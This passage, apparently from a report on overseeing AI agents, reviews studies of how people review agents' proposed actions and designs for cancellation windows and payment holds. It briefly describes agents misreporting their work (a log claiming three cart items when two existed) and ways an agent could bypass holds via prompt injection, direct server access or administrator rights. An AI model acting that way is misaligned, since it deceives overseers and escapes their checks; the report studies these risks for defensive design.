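A program can also refuse unnecessarily. kansberry got the error when two automated processes shared a configuration, even though the first had reportedly not changed it. In a busy database, a program that refused whenever anything in the supplier table changed might never delete a row. Checking only the 12 rows avoids this, but it could miss a relevant change elsewhere, such as a new unpaid invoice from one of those suppliers. The company has to decide which facts the reviewer was relying on.

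The recheck has to be part of the action. If a program checks the rows and sends the deletion a second later, someone can edit a row during that second. A database can prevent this by locking the rows and performing both steps in one transaction. If the company also holds approved actions for 10 minutes, the program should recheck at the end of the wait. If the recheck fails, the program should prepare a new preview and point out what has changed, in this case that 12 rows have become 400.

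The company can lock rows in its own database while a reviewer decides, but it can't prevent changes in outside services, such as a supplier's bank account or a customer's inbox.

### Effects beyond the preview

Many databases contain triggers, small programs that run automatically when a row changes. A list of the matching rows doesn't show what a trigger will do. A trial run in a transaction activates the trigger, so the preview can report the trigger's changes inside the database. But if the trigger tells an outside service to email each deleted supplier, the trial may send real emails, which a rollback can't undo.

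Previews of deletions in Kubernetes have a similar gap. After a user deletes an object, outside programs may start cleaning up at any time and in any order, and the server removes the object only once they have finished. A dry run doesn't start the cleanup, so the preview can't show its results.

A preview also shows little about how people will react. If an agent drafts messages telling 12 suppliers that the company has closed their accounts, the reviewer can check every word and address before the messages go out. But one supplier may still respond by cancelling a delivery that the company needs on Friday.

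Finally, a preview can be accurate and still describe a payment to a thief. If the cleaning firm's invoice is a forgery, the preview will correctly show the forger's account number. Also showing the account that the company paid last month would let the reviewer compare the two numbers.

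## Do people catch harmful actions when shown a preview?

People approve many harmful actions even when the preview is accurate, and how many they approve depends largely on what the preview includes. In an experiment by Hossain and colleagues, reviewers with a conventional approval prompt approved 55.0% of the requests that broke the user's instructions. The rate was 32.5% for reviewers who also saw the full history of the task, and 24.2% for those who saw both the history and a statement of the action's consequences.

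### One request on four screens

Many of the harmful requests were hard to spot because the last step looked harmless on its own. In one example, an auditor was supposed to receive only summary totals, but the agent copies raw invoice rows into report.csv. Copying the rows discloses nothing while the file stays inside the company, but sending the file to the auditor breaks the restriction. The user did ask the agent to send the auditor something, so they would object only if they knew what was in the file.

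Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative violation. A local violation, such as a payment to a forbidden recipient, is visible in the request itself. They tested both kinds on four screens. For the auditor's file, the screens would show the following:

- The conventional prompt gives a short description of the action, such as sending a report to the auditor.
- The detailed prompt adds the exact contents of the tool call, including the file name and the recipient.
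- The full log adds the user's original instruction and a list of everything the agent has done, in time order. One entry records that the agent selected raw invoice rows.
- The consequence screen contains the same facts as the log but links the relevant ones. Just above the buttons, it states that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that the agent would be sending it to the auditor. It doesn't call this a violation, so the reviewer still has to compare it with the instruction.

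Eighty unpaid volunteers took part, 20 for each screen. Each judged 12 requests, half of them harmful, which made 960 decisions in all.

| Screen | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional prompt | 66 of 120 (55.0%) | 110 of 120 (91.7%) | 16.3 seconds |
| Detailed prompt | 52 of 120 (43.3%) | 108 of 120 (90.0%) | 23.4 seconds |
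| Full log | 39 of 120 (32.5%) | 105 of 120 (87.5%) | 38.6 seconds |
| Consequence screen | 29 of 120 (24.2%) | 103 of 120 (85.8%) | 33.2 seconds |

Reviewers with the consequence screen approved 37 fewer harmful requests than those with the conventional prompt, and the log alone accounts for 27 of these. Most of the improvement therefore came from showing reviewers the user's instruction and the agent's history. The log screen added both at once, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

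Whether the statement of consequences improved on the log is less certain. Each group's 120 decisions on harmful requests came from only 20 people, so a few unusually careless people in one group could explain a gap of ten. After allowing for differences between people and between scenarios, Hossain and colleagues estimate that the statement reduced harmful approvals by 7.9 percentage points. Their 95% interval, the range that has a 95% chance of containing the true difference if their statistical model is right, runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. The statement probably helps, but the data are also compatible with no effect or a small increase in harmful approvals. The researchers had not registered their analysis in advance and describe it as exploratory.

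The statement did not visibly help reviewers catch violations that depended on a chain of several steps. They approved 7 of 30 such requests with the log and 7 of 30 with the statement. If the agent had copied the raw rows into a spreadsheet, charted them and put the chart in a report, a single sentence might not make clear how the report was connected to the rows. Hossain and colleagues suggest a diagram or a step-by-step account for these cases.

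Everyone in the experiment saw correct statements. In real use, the statements would come from the monitoring program, which missed about one violation in nine. A reviewer who has learned to rely on the statement may stop checking the log beneath it. This tendency to accept what a machine proposes without checking it is called automation bias. Hossain and colleagues recognise the danger and propose a further study with deliberately wrong statements.

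The monitoring program can also block an action without asking anyone. In separate trials with two small open-weight models, it cut the number of malicious runs that ended in an unauthorised action from 52 to 6 out of 120 for one model, and from 58 to 7 out of 120 for the other. Each model also completed four fewer of its 120 harmless tasks. A reviewer is more useful when the program can't check whether an action breaks an instruction, but when it can, as with "summary totals only", blocking the action is probably safer than relying on a reviewer to notice the violation.

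### What the extra caution costs

At the experiment's median review times, a reviewer would spend about 14 minutes a day checking the accounts agent's 50 payments with the conventional prompt, 32 minutes with the log and 28 minutes with the consequence screen. Participants also rated their workload higher with the two more informative screens, at about 44 out of 100 for the log and 43 for the consequence screen, compared with 27 for the conventional prompt.

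Reviewers also refused more legitimate requests when they saw more information. They refused 10 of 120 with the conventional prompt and 17 of 120 with the consequence screen. The difference may be due to chance, but it could matter a great deal in a company where nearly all requests are legitimate.

If 10 of 1,000 requests were harmful and reviewers behaved as they did in the experiment, those using the conventional prompt would approve five or six of the harmful requests and refuse about 83 of the 990 legitimate ones. With the consequence screen, they would approve two or three harmful requests and refuse about 140 legitimate ones. The company would therefore stop about three more harmful actions but mistakenly refuse about 58 more legitimate requests. That tradeoff is worthwhile if each harmful action is a $2,000 payment to a thief and each mistaken refusal can be resolved with a phone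 call, but not if the agent is only filing documents.

Real reviewers would probably behave differently, because half the requests in the experiment were harmful, which gave participants reason to be suspicious. When harmful requests are rare, people get used to approving, and fewer than one in seven of 1,053 paid testers stopped the single dangerous command that Anthropic inserted into their coding sessions.

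### Actions that go beyond the task

People also approve actions they never asked for, even when the prompt describes those actions plainly. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and errands. Eleven of the assistant's 18 actions were necessary for its assigned tasks, and the other seven went beyond them. One group of 34 people had to allow or deny every action.

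That group approved 96 of the 238 unrequested actions they saw, or 40.3%. Thirty of the 34 people let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, but only seven let it post publicly that the user was travelling. Twelve people approved each of three other actions: permanently deleting an old timesheet, reading the user's recent bank transactions, and reading private messages.

Some of these approvals were reasonable, since Yan counted any action outside the assigned task as overreach, and a traveller might be glad of a call to the airport. But even without that call, the group approved 66 of 204 unrequested actions, about a third, including some that few people would want an assistant to take unasked. The bank account and messages were fictional, so participants had less reason to protect them than their own. They also decided quickly, in about eight seconds per action on average.

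### Faster reviews and misplaced confidence

If reviewers miss problems because the relevant facts are hard to find, a better layout should help. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to design one for Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research system whose agent browses the web. The researchers ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. In the second and third, participants checked finished tasks instead of pending actions, so those studies tested how well people find errors in an agent's work and are only indirect evidence about previews.

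In the first study, participants used the existing display, which lists the agent's steps with summaries and screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent had failed to find the youth price and estimated it, and only three of the six participants noticed. In another task, a participant believed a log entry that the agent had added three items to a food order, although the cart contained only two.

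The second study compared three kinds of summary. Participants recognised 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text linked to evidence, and 65% with a checklist of what a correct answer required and what the agent had assumed. Each summary came with different tasks, which may explain some of the difference. But the participants' explanations suggest that the kind of summary mattered too. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often wrote that the agent's process seemed reasonable. A flowchart can show a sensible series of steps without showing that the agent misread a price at one of them.

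In the third study, the researchers combined the checklist with the full record, so that clicking a requirement led to the evidence for it. Each participant judged four answers with this design and four with the old display. Overall accuracy hardly changed, at 77.1% with the new design and 72.9% with the old. When participants correctly identified a wrong answer, they took an average of 230 seconds with the new design and 271 with the old.

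Participants were faster with the new design, but the published averages imply that they caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each design. The small gain in accuracy came entirely from the correct answers, two of which participants had wrongly rejected with the old design.

The new display also made people more confident when they were wrong. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants who accepted a wrong answer rated their confidence at 3.6 with the old display and 4.8 with the new one. The sample is small, and the interval around this effect barely excludes zero. One likely cause is the checklist's green ticks. The researchers filled in the checklist by hand from the agent's own account, so a requirement got a tick even if the agent had wrongly reported meeting it. Hossain and colleagues avoided this problem by building their statements from a separate record of the agent's tool calls.

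False confidence also appeared in a larger study of programmers. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to complete Python tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code passed the basic automatic checks but broke one of the written requirements. Participants fixed 28 of 71 such defects, though the instructions had warned them that the checks covered only basic functions. In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

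A company therefore can't find its weak reviews by asking reviewers how sure they are. Time spent on the task was more informative. Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, though part of that difference is the time it takes to make a repair. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the defects and beginners fixed 17%, while experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

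Seeing the checks fail seemed to make participants more alert, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects in tasks that came right after a visible check failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Those 11 tasks came from only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. If the effect is real, someone who catches a forged invoice in the morning may be little more alert than usual when reviewing payments that afternoon.

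### Whole plans and single steps

A reviewer can also judge the agent's plan before work starts, instead of each action as it comes up. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of individual permission requests. Anthropic takes this as evidence that people examine plans more closely.

The gap could also arise because a plan contains more steps to object to. If a user had a 3% chance of objecting to each of 16 independent steps, the chance of at least one objection would be 1 − 0.97¹⁶, or about 39%. Users could then reject 13 times as many plans as single requests without giving each step any more attention. This is only an illustration, because real plans differ in length and their steps depend on one another.

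Users may also reject a plan because they want changes. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers about how they supervise coding agents. The developers described planning as a negotiation. They asked the agent why it wanted two classes (units of code) where one might do, told it which of several approaches to take, and sometimes wrote the crucial lines themselves. A developer can therefore reject a plan to get a simpler design without having found any danger in it. Anthropic doesn't break down the reasons for rejection, so the 39% can't be read as the rate at which users caught mistakes. A single command leaves less to negotiate, and most of the requests that users approved were probably safe.

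After agreeing on a plan, many of the developers rarely watched the agent work, and they mostly skimmed its logs when they looked at them. Several treated the plan as a reliable account of what the agent had done, and judged the finished code partly by how good the plan had looked. "I don't care what it does in between," one said. Others were stricter, and one read and approved every line of code in serious projects.

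The interviews took place in the summer of 2025, and 12 of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The developers generally gave their agents small tasks, which made it less risky not to watch them. Leaving an agent to run for hours based on its plan is riskier.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, tested plans and steps more directly. They had 48 people supervise an agent on live websites under four arrangements, which differed in how the person and the agent divided the work and how closely the person had to follow it. The agent took fewer problematic actions under the plan-based arrangements, but people's ability to stop such an action once it appeared on the screen did not improve as much. Whether participants stepped in depended partly on whether they recognised that a risky moment called for their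 judgment.

This fits what a reviewer can learn from a plan and from a single step. A reviewer who reads a plan to delete inactive suppliers can tell the agent to keep the seasonal ones before it deletes anything. But only an exact preview just before the deletion could reveal the 388 suppliers that a colleague marked inactive later.

A plan also doesn't help if the reviewer has forgotten it by the time the agent asks to act. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of how delegation to agents goes wrong, notes that many products now show raw records of the agent's actions, but argues that these alone don't ensure effective oversight. It recommends organising the display around how the user expects the agent to do the task. The consequence screen did something similar by quoting the original instruction beside the pending action.

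Users can also set general rules in advance, but this gave weaker protection in Yan's experiment. A second group of 35 people chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which put off most decisions until the assistant was ready to act. The assistant carried out 148 of the 245 unrequested actions in this group, or 60.4%, compared with 40.3% in the group that decided on every action. In 133 of the 148 cases, the participant had approved the action when asked.

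Yan's experiment doesn't establish why people who had set rules approved more. Yan also recruited some extra people for the rules group alone, so assignment was not fully random. But the 16 "never" rules did block 31 unrequested actions without anyone having to notice a problem.

A refusal can also be too narrow. If a reviewer stops the accounts agent from emailing a supplier's bank details, the agent may then try to post them in a shared chat channel, and the reviewer has to catch the same disclosure again. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, recommends giving users separate ways to deny a single action and to rule out a whole approach. The reviewer could then forbid the agent to share bank details outside the company by any route.

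## How does a cancellation window work, and how long should it be?

The right length for a cancellation window depends mainly on how soon a person is likely to look at the waiting action. The window is useful only if it runs in a program that the agent doesn't control.

### Held, then cancelled or executed

With a hold in place, each of the accounts agent's payments goes through these states:

1. Proposed: the agent submits a tool call with a payee, an account number and an amount.
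2. Held: the payment program stores those details, sets a release time and notifies someone.
3. Cancelled or executed: if a person cancels in time, the program discards the payment. Otherwise it makes its final checks and sends the money.

An email standard, *The JSON Meta Application Protocol (JMAP) for Mail* (Jenkins and Newman, 2019), defines very similar states. A waiting message is "pending". It becomes "canceled" if someone stops it, or "final" once the server has passed it to at least one recipient and can't recall it. A message to 12 suppliers is therefore final as soon as one copy can't be recalled.

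Under this standard, a cancellation is a request that can fail. If the message has already been sent, the server returns an error. Deleting the email from the mailbox doesn't stop delivery, and neither does deleting the server's record of it. A payment queue needs equally strict rules. Deleting an invoice doesn't cancel the payment, and the screen should show "cancelled" only after the payment program confirms the cancellation.

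Someone may also click at the last moment. The email provider Fastmail gives users 15 seconds to take back a message, but its software has the server hold the message for 20, as Gondwana explains in *Undo Send Saves the Day When You Hit Send Too Fast*. The extra five seconds make it very likely that a click at the fifteenth second will still work.

### Keeping the hold out of the agent's reach

Telling the agent to wait 10 minutes before paying isn't enough, because a prompt injection could make it skip the wait. The timer isn't safe in the software that runs the model either. In *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)*, a proposed security specification for agents, Errico (2026) argues that this layer can't be a reliable boundary because it processes untrusted material. Errico would put the controls where tool calls reach outside systems.

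Even a separate timer doesn't help if the agent can act without waiting for it. *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) describes PunkGo, a program that checks and records agents' actions on a personal computer and can hold some of them for a person's approval. But the agent runs each command itself and then submits the result to PunkGo, so a hold could delay the record of a command that has already run. Something else has to keep the agent from running the command during the hold.

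For payments, that means only the payment program should have the key to the bank account. GitHub, a service for storing and releasing software, has a similar safeguard. Its *Deployments and environments* says that a release that needs approval can't read the passwords stored for the live system until a reviewer approves it. GitHub can also prevent whoever started a release from approving it. By default, though, administrators can bypass these protections, so an agent with an administrator's account might be able to skip the wait.

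An agent could easily avoid Fastmail's hold. The message waits on the server, but only because the user's email software requests the delay. An agent that contacted the server directly could leave out the request. Deletions through Railway's API once bypassed its 48-hour undo period in much the same way. A company that wants every message held has to set the delay on the server.

### Checking permissions again at release

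Permissions can change while an action waits. If the company suspends the accounts agent at 2:05 because of strange payments, it presumably doesn't want the payments queued at 2:00 to go out at 2:10. A program that checked the agent's permissions only when it queued the payments would send them anyway.

*Faramesh* (2026), a design for a program that controls agents' access to tools, separates approval from permission to run. When a person approves a held action, the program records the approval and then evaluates the action again under its current rules. PunkGo also repeats its checks on approved actions, including whether the agent is still active and still has the necessary permissions.

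Held payments also complicate the daily ceiling. Suppose the agent has already paid out $24,000 and proposes three more payments of $400. Each would fit under the $25,000 limit alone, but together they would bring the total to $25,200. If the program counts only completed payments, it will queue all three, and a second check at release will have to refuse the last one. PunkGo, which has its own budget for agents' actions, avoids this problem by reserving the amount an action will use as soon as it holds the action.

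### What the notice has to include

Under the UK financial regulator's *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (FCA, 2024), a bank that delays a suspicious payment must notify the customer by the end of the next business day. The bank must tell the customer about the delay, the reason for it, and anything the customer needs to provide or do. The regulator also expects the notice to give the grounds for suspicion, so that the customer understands the risk.

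For the accounts agent's 10-minute hold, the notice has to arrive almost immediately. Besides the payment details shown in the preview, it should state when the payment will be released and what will happen if nobody responds. A notice that reads "Payment pending" would leave the reviewer unsure whether ignoring it stops the payment or sends it. If a rule flagged the payment, for example because the account number is new, the notice should include the reason.

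Errico warns that attackers can forge approval prompts, so the payment program should write the notice rather than the agent. The notice also needs to go somewhere the agent can't reach, because an agent that manages the reviewer's inbox could archive it as routine mail.

British banks must not send a notice if they suspect that the customer is part of the fraud. An accounts office has a similar problem when it suspects an invoice. If the reviewer writes to the address on the invoice to check the new account number, a forger will confirm it. Calling a number the company already had on file would be safer.

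### While the payment waits

After paying the cleaning firm, the accounts agent might mark the invoice as paid and email the firm to confirm. If the payment tool reports success when it has only queued the payment, the agent will do both too early. If the reviewer then cancels, the books will be wrong and the firm will be expecting money that isn't coming. The tool should return a result such as "held until 2:10", and the agent should wait until the payment goes through before updating the invoice or emailing the firm.

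While one action is on hold, PunkGo lets an agent keep submitting actions that don't need a hold, so the accounts agent could check the next invoice. *AutoSwarm* (2026), a paper on groups of cooperating agents, proposes recording each wait with the original request, the person or agent who should respond, and the context needed to resume. It also proposes checking for circular waits. For example, if the company wouldn't release a payment until the supplier confirmed receiving it, the payment would never leave.

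Holds add up when each step depends on the one before. A task with six such steps and a 10-minute hold on each would take at least an hour, even if nobody found anything wrong. A company can avoid some of this delay by holding only the steps that have effects outside the company and letting the agent prepare everything else without a hold. It could also hold related payments as one batch, though the reviewer would then have more to check at once.

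People outside the company have to wait too. When the FCA consulted on its guidance, some respondents worried that a merchant who saw no money arrive might assume the buyer had cancelled and not send the goods, and that the bank might then release the payment days later.

### When nobody responds

GitHub lets teams choose what happens to a software release if nobody responds. A wait timer delays the release for a set period and then stops holding it back, so the release proceeds by default, as in management by exception. A required reviewer must approve the release before it proceeds, as in management by consent with a deadline. GitHub's *Reviewing deployments* explains that the release fails automatically if nobody approves it within 30 days.

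If the only reviewer is away for four hours, the accounts agent will propose about 25 payments in that time. If payments go through by default when nobody responds, any bad ones will be sent with the rest. Letting them expire instead stops all of them, so someone has to start the good ones again.

A rough calculation can help the company choose. If one payment in 500 is wrong and the company loses the full $400 each time, the expected loss is 80 cents per payment, or $20 for all 25. Executing on silence is cheaper if failing to make a good payment costs more than about 80 cents in late fees, staff time and annoyed suppliers. It probably does. But if one email in 500 would disclose the payroll and cause $100,000 in damage, the expected loss is $200 per email. Few routine emails are worth that much to send on time, so these emails should expire if nobody responds.

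PunkGo treats a timeout as a refusal. After either one, it deducts a fifth of the held action's cost from the agent's budget, to discourage the agent from flooding the reviewer with requests. An agent can therefore lose some of its budget because the reviewer didn't respond in time, even if all its requests were sensible.

An expiry can go unnoticed as well. Microsoft's business email service can send messages to a moderator before delivery. Microsoft's *Moderated recipients in Exchange Online* explains that a request expires after two days if the moderator ignores it. The sender receives a notice, but it may come late because the service processes expired messages only every seven days. An agent also needs this notice, or it may carry on as if its message had arrived.

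A missed deadline can also trigger a new decision. In *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026), an action can wait for a condition to be met, such as a security check finishing. If the deadline passes first, the control program evaluates the action again and will often pause it or refer it to a person. Similarly, the accounts office could ask a second reviewer to look at a large payment if the first doesn't answer in time.

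### Delays already used for email, blockchains and banks

Email delays are usually short. Google's *How to undo send in Gmail for up to 30 seconds* lists choices of 5, 10, 20 and 30 seconds. That is enough time for someone who notices a missing attachment just after clicking "send", because they are already looking at the screen. But when an agent sends the message, nobody may be watching.

The older version of Outlook allows a much longer hold. Microsoft's *Delay or schedule sending email messages* describes a rule that keeps all outgoing mail in the Outbox for up to 120 minutes, except for messages the user chooses to exempt. Two hours would give a busy person a reasonable chance to check an agent's messages, but the delay would be annoying in a conversation where the other side expects an answer in minutes.

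Some financial programs on blockchains, which are shared public ledgers, delay changes to their rules for days. After holders of a program's voting tokens approve a change, a separate program called a time lock holds it until the delay ends. The published code of the time lock used by Compound, a lending service, allows a delay of 2 to 30 days. Someone then has 14 days to trigger the change, or it lapses. Users who dislike a change can't necessarily cancel it, but they have time to withdraw their money.

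A long delay doesn't guarantee that anyone will find a mistake. In September 2021, an approved update to Compound contained an error that let some users claim far too many tokens. Nobody caught it before the update took effect, and the fix had to go through the same voting and waiting process, which took about a week. A company that delays its agent's actions should therefore let people make urgent corrections without the same wait.

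A UK bank can hold a payment until the end of the fourth business day after it receives the order, but only if it has reasonable grounds to suspect that someone other than the customer has committed fraud. It must establish those grounds by the end of the next business day. The FCA points out that an unusual payment isn't necessarily suspicious. Once the bank has established that it should make the payment, it must do so at once. The bank is liable for any interest or late-payment charges the delay causes.

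*Exploring safeguards in digital payments to curb frauds* (2026), an April discussion paper from India's central bank, proposes a one-hour delay on many transfers of ₹10,000 or more (a little over $100), whether or not they look suspicious. The customer could cancel for any reason during that hour. Transfers above that amount account for about 45% of reported fraud cases but 98.5% of the money lost, so the delay would spare small payments and still apply to the transfers that cause nearly all the losses. Merchant payments and recurring payments would be exempt.

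The RBI expects the delay to help because fraudsters rush their victims and keep pressuring them until the money is gone. A threatening phone call wouldn't work on an accounts agent, though it might work on the clerk who instructs it. With an agent, the one-hour delay would mainly give someone time to check the payment.

Customers could also exempt a payee from the delay, and the RBI acknowledges that fraudsters might persuade them to do so. A forged invoice could similarly trick an agent into exempting the forger's account and paying it a moment later. Any addition to the exempt list therefore needs its own hold. The RBI's paper includes a similar precaution in another proposal, under which older and disabled customers would name a trusted person to help authenticate large transfers. Replacing that person would take 24 hours. Punjabi Jagran's *RBI New Rules* (2026) reports that the bank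 proposed draft rules in November that would let account holders choose a trusted person to authenticate transfers, with approval due within an hour.

According to the RBI, Singapore's banks must impose a cooling-off period of at least 12 hours after certain risky steps, such as setting up digital banking on a new device or making a first transfer to a new payee. The accounts office could similarly hold routine payments for 10 minutes and the first payment to any new account number overnight. Very few payments would wait overnight, and the company would have the most time to check the kind of payment a forged invoice is most likely to produce.

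### Timed holds in agent products

The guides to Claude Code, ChatGPT and Mistral's Work describe prompts and ways to stop the agent, but not a fixed delay between approving an action and executing it. The holds in PunkGo and *Faramesh* mostly wait for an answer, and PunkGo never executes a held action just because time has run out. In 2026, a company that wants a true cancellation window for its agent may have to get it from the service that carries out the action. For example, GitHub's timer can delay a coding agent's release, and a mail server can delay every message, including the agent's.

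There may be a good reason for the gap. A programmer watching an agent edit files wouldn't want to wait 10 minutes after each edit, especially when the edits are easy to undo. Delays make more sense for an agent that works in the background and sends things to other people.

### An illustrative model of the best length

A simple model shows how the length of the window affects the result. It is only an illustration, and the numbers below are invented. Let T be the length of the window in minutes, m the average time until someone looks at a held payment, and q the chance that this person recognises a bad one. If somebody is equally likely to look in any given minute, the chance of stopping a bad payment is:

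q(1 − e^(−T/m))

The part in brackets is the chance that someone looks before the window closes. Suppose the accounts office takes an average of 20 minutes to look at a payment and recognises half of the bad ones. With a 10-minute hold, there is about a 39% chance that someone looks in time, so the hold stops about 20% of bad payments.

A longer window stops more of them but delays every payment. Let b be the share of payments that are bad, L the loss from each one, and k the cost of delaying a payment by one minute. The average net benefit per payment is:

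bLq(1 − e^(−T/m)) − kT

With b = 0.002, L = $400 and k = $0.005, the first minute of holding saves an average of about 2 cents per payment and costs half a cent. Later minutes save less, because someone has probably looked already. The window should end when another minute would save no more than it costs. If bLq is greater than km, this happens at:

T* = m ln(bLq/(km))

If bLq is no greater than km, even the first minute isn't worth its cost, and the best window is zero. For the accounts agent, bLq is $0.40 and km is $0.10, so the best window is 20 × ln 4, or about 28 minutes.

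| Window | Bad payments stopped | Average saving per payment | Average cost of delay | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 1% | 1.0¢ | 0.3¢ | 0.7¢ |
| 10 minutes | 20% | 15.7¢ | 5.0¢ | 10.7¢ |
| 28 minutes | 38% | 30.1¢ | 14.0¢ | 16.1¢ |
| 1 hour | 48% | 38.0¢ | 30.0¢ | 8.0¢ |
| 2 hours | 50% | 39.9¢ | 60.0¢ | −20.1¢ |

Gmail's longest cancellation window would stop only about one bad payment in 80, while a two-hour hold would be worse than no hold. With 50 payments a day, lengthening the window from 10 minutes to 28 would be worth about $2.70 a day, so the exact length doesn't matter much within that range.

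Getting someone to look sooner would help more. If a better notification cut the average time from 20 minutes to 5, the best window would fall to about 14 minutes but would stop 47% of bad payments. The net benefit would nearly double, to about 31 cents per payment. If the average time rose above 80 minutes, no window would be worthwhile, because the company would be delaying all its payments for very occasional checks.

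The best length also depends on the size of the payment. With the other numbers unchanged, a $2,000 payment justifies a hold of about an hour, and a payment under $100 justifies none. This is a reason to delay only payments above a threshold, as the RBI proposed, instead of applying one delay to every payment.

### Where the model goes wrong

The model assumes that a reviewer is equally likely to check at any time, but real reviewers have meetings and go home at night. If the accounts agent starts a payment at 3:00 a.m., a 28-minute hold is almost useless, however quickly staff respond during the day. *A Design Space for Intelligent Agents in Mixed-Initiative Visual Analytics* (Stähle, Jansen op de Haar et al., 2025), a review of 90 data-analysis systems, suggests that people could tell software agents when they are available. The payment program could then pause the countdown while the reviewer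 is away.

Even during office hours, the average wait for review isn't enough to choose a window. Suppose the reviewer opens the queue exactly every 40 minutes and payments arrive evenly. The average wait is still 20 minutes, but a 10-minute hold now stops 12.5% of bad payments instead of 20%. The best window becomes 40 minutes, because by then the reviewer has seen every payment.

The chance of recognising a bad payment also varies, because someone who opens it with 30 seconds left has less time to check it than someone who opens it with 20 minutes left. Experiments on vetoes show how much people struggle with short deadlines. But a longer hold also produces a longer queue. At the accounts office's usual pace, a 28-minute hold contains about three payments, which is manageable. Errico notes, however, that agents can make hundreds of tool calls a minute. Even at 100 a minute, a 10-minute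 hold would contain 1,000 actions.

A forged invoice may be much harder to recognise than an honest mistake. If the reviewer would spot only one forgery in ten, bLq falls to 8 cents, which is less than km, so under the model forgeries don't justify any hold. An attacker can also send the invoice when reviewers are slow to respond, such as the Friday evening before a holiday. The company's average response time then greatly understates how long reviewers will take to respond to the payments that matter most.

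The harm from a delay rarely grows at a steady rate. Holding a payment on Tuesday costs almost nothing if the invoice is due on Friday, but one extra minute just before the bank's last transfer of the week could make the payment late and incur a fee. If an invoice isn't due yet, the company could hold the payment for days, as long as it doesn't mind keeping the money set aside.

Finally, in the model every good payment waits for the whole window. If the program released each payment as soon as a reviewer had checked it, as the FCA requires of banks, the average wait under a 28-minute hold would fall to about 15 minutes, and the net benefit would rise from about 16 cents to 23 cents. With early release, if any window is worthwhile in this model, a longer one is always better. At the extreme, each payment waits until someone checks it, which is management by consent. But this conclusion assumes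 that the reviewer's time is free, which isn't true at 50 payments a day.

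## Can people veto an action in the time they are given?

People often miss a machine's mistakes when they are hurried or busy, even when they could stop the action with a click. The closest evidence comes from experiments with pilots, air traffic controllers and drone operators, published between 1999 and 2016. None of the experiments involved language-model agents, and an aircraft keeps moving while its supervisor thinks, so the results apply only partly to an agent that pays invoices.

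### Thirty seconds to stop a drone

*Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005) describes an MIT experiment that came close to testing a cancellation window. Twelve people, some students and some military personnel, each supervised four simulated drones that had to destroy 19 targets on a tight schedule. Sometimes a message removed a target from the list during the mission, and the operator then had to make sure no drone fired on it.

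Nine of the operators armed and fired the weapons themselves. Of these nine, three had a text schedule, three had a colour-coded timeline, and three had a timeline that also predicted busy periods and suggested changes. For the remaining three operators, the computer armed and fired the weapons automatically. Up to 30 seconds before each action, a box appeared that let the operator veto it. Every operator did a calm session with seven unexpected events and a busy one with 13.

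In the calm session, the four groups' scores did not differ significantly. In the busy session, the veto group scored significantly higher than the group that received suggestions, but not significantly higher than the other two.

The drones destroyed one wrong target in the calm sessions and seven in the busy ones. Each operator had about two chances to make this mistake in the calm session and three in the busy one, so the error rate rose from roughly 1 in 24 to 7 in 36. A red message and an audible alert announced each change of orders.

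In a shorter paper on the same experiment, *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, Cummings and Mitchell note that the veto group destroyed more wrong targets than the two groups with timelines, although it had the best grasp of what was happening at the time. They suspect that automation bias made the operators content to let the computer fire without checking each target against the updated orders.

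The evidence for this is weak. If the displays made no difference, a gap this large or larger between the groups would appear by chance about 88% of the time. The people with the text schedule also made more of these errors than the two timeline groups, and they fired every weapon by hand, so automatic firing can't explain their mistakes. The effect of a busy session is better supported than any effect of the veto. The experiment tested only the 30-second limit, so it can't show whether a full minute would have helped.

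Still, Mitchell and colleagues note that the US Army often ran its Patriot missile system in a similar mode, and that the system shot down a British and an American aircraft during the Iraq war, killing three people.

Supervising by veto also took effort. The veto group answered commanders' questions no faster than the group with the text schedule, which suggests that people in the veto group had little attention to spare. Mitchell and colleagues think these people had to work harder to keep track of actions they weren't taking themselves.

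The researchers also measured how long drones went without attention they needed, for example while circling a target or flying through a danger zone. In the busy sessions, 72% of this time was due to the operator not noticing the problem, and only 11% to the operator being busy with another drone. The figures for the calm sessions were 63% and 5%. A reviewer may therefore let a bad payment through without knowing it was waiting, and a few more seconds to cancel it wouldn't help.

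### Pilots who approved the wrong thing

Time pressure also weakens checks that require a person's approval. Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, had 30 Boeing 757 pilots fly eight simulated descents. Air traffic control sent instructions, the cockpit computers proposed how to carry them out, and the pilots could refuse. Each descent contained a conflict that should have made the pilot object. The pilots often failed to notice it, especially under time pressure, and let the computers proceed.

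*Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems* (Olson and Sarter, 1999) distinguishes goal conflicts, where the instruction itself is wrong, from implementation conflicts, where the computer carries out a correct instruction in an unexpected way. An order to descend to an altitude above the aircraft is a goal conflict. The pilots in the study were worse at detecting implementation conflicts, and they were most likely to miss one when the computer did more than they expected.

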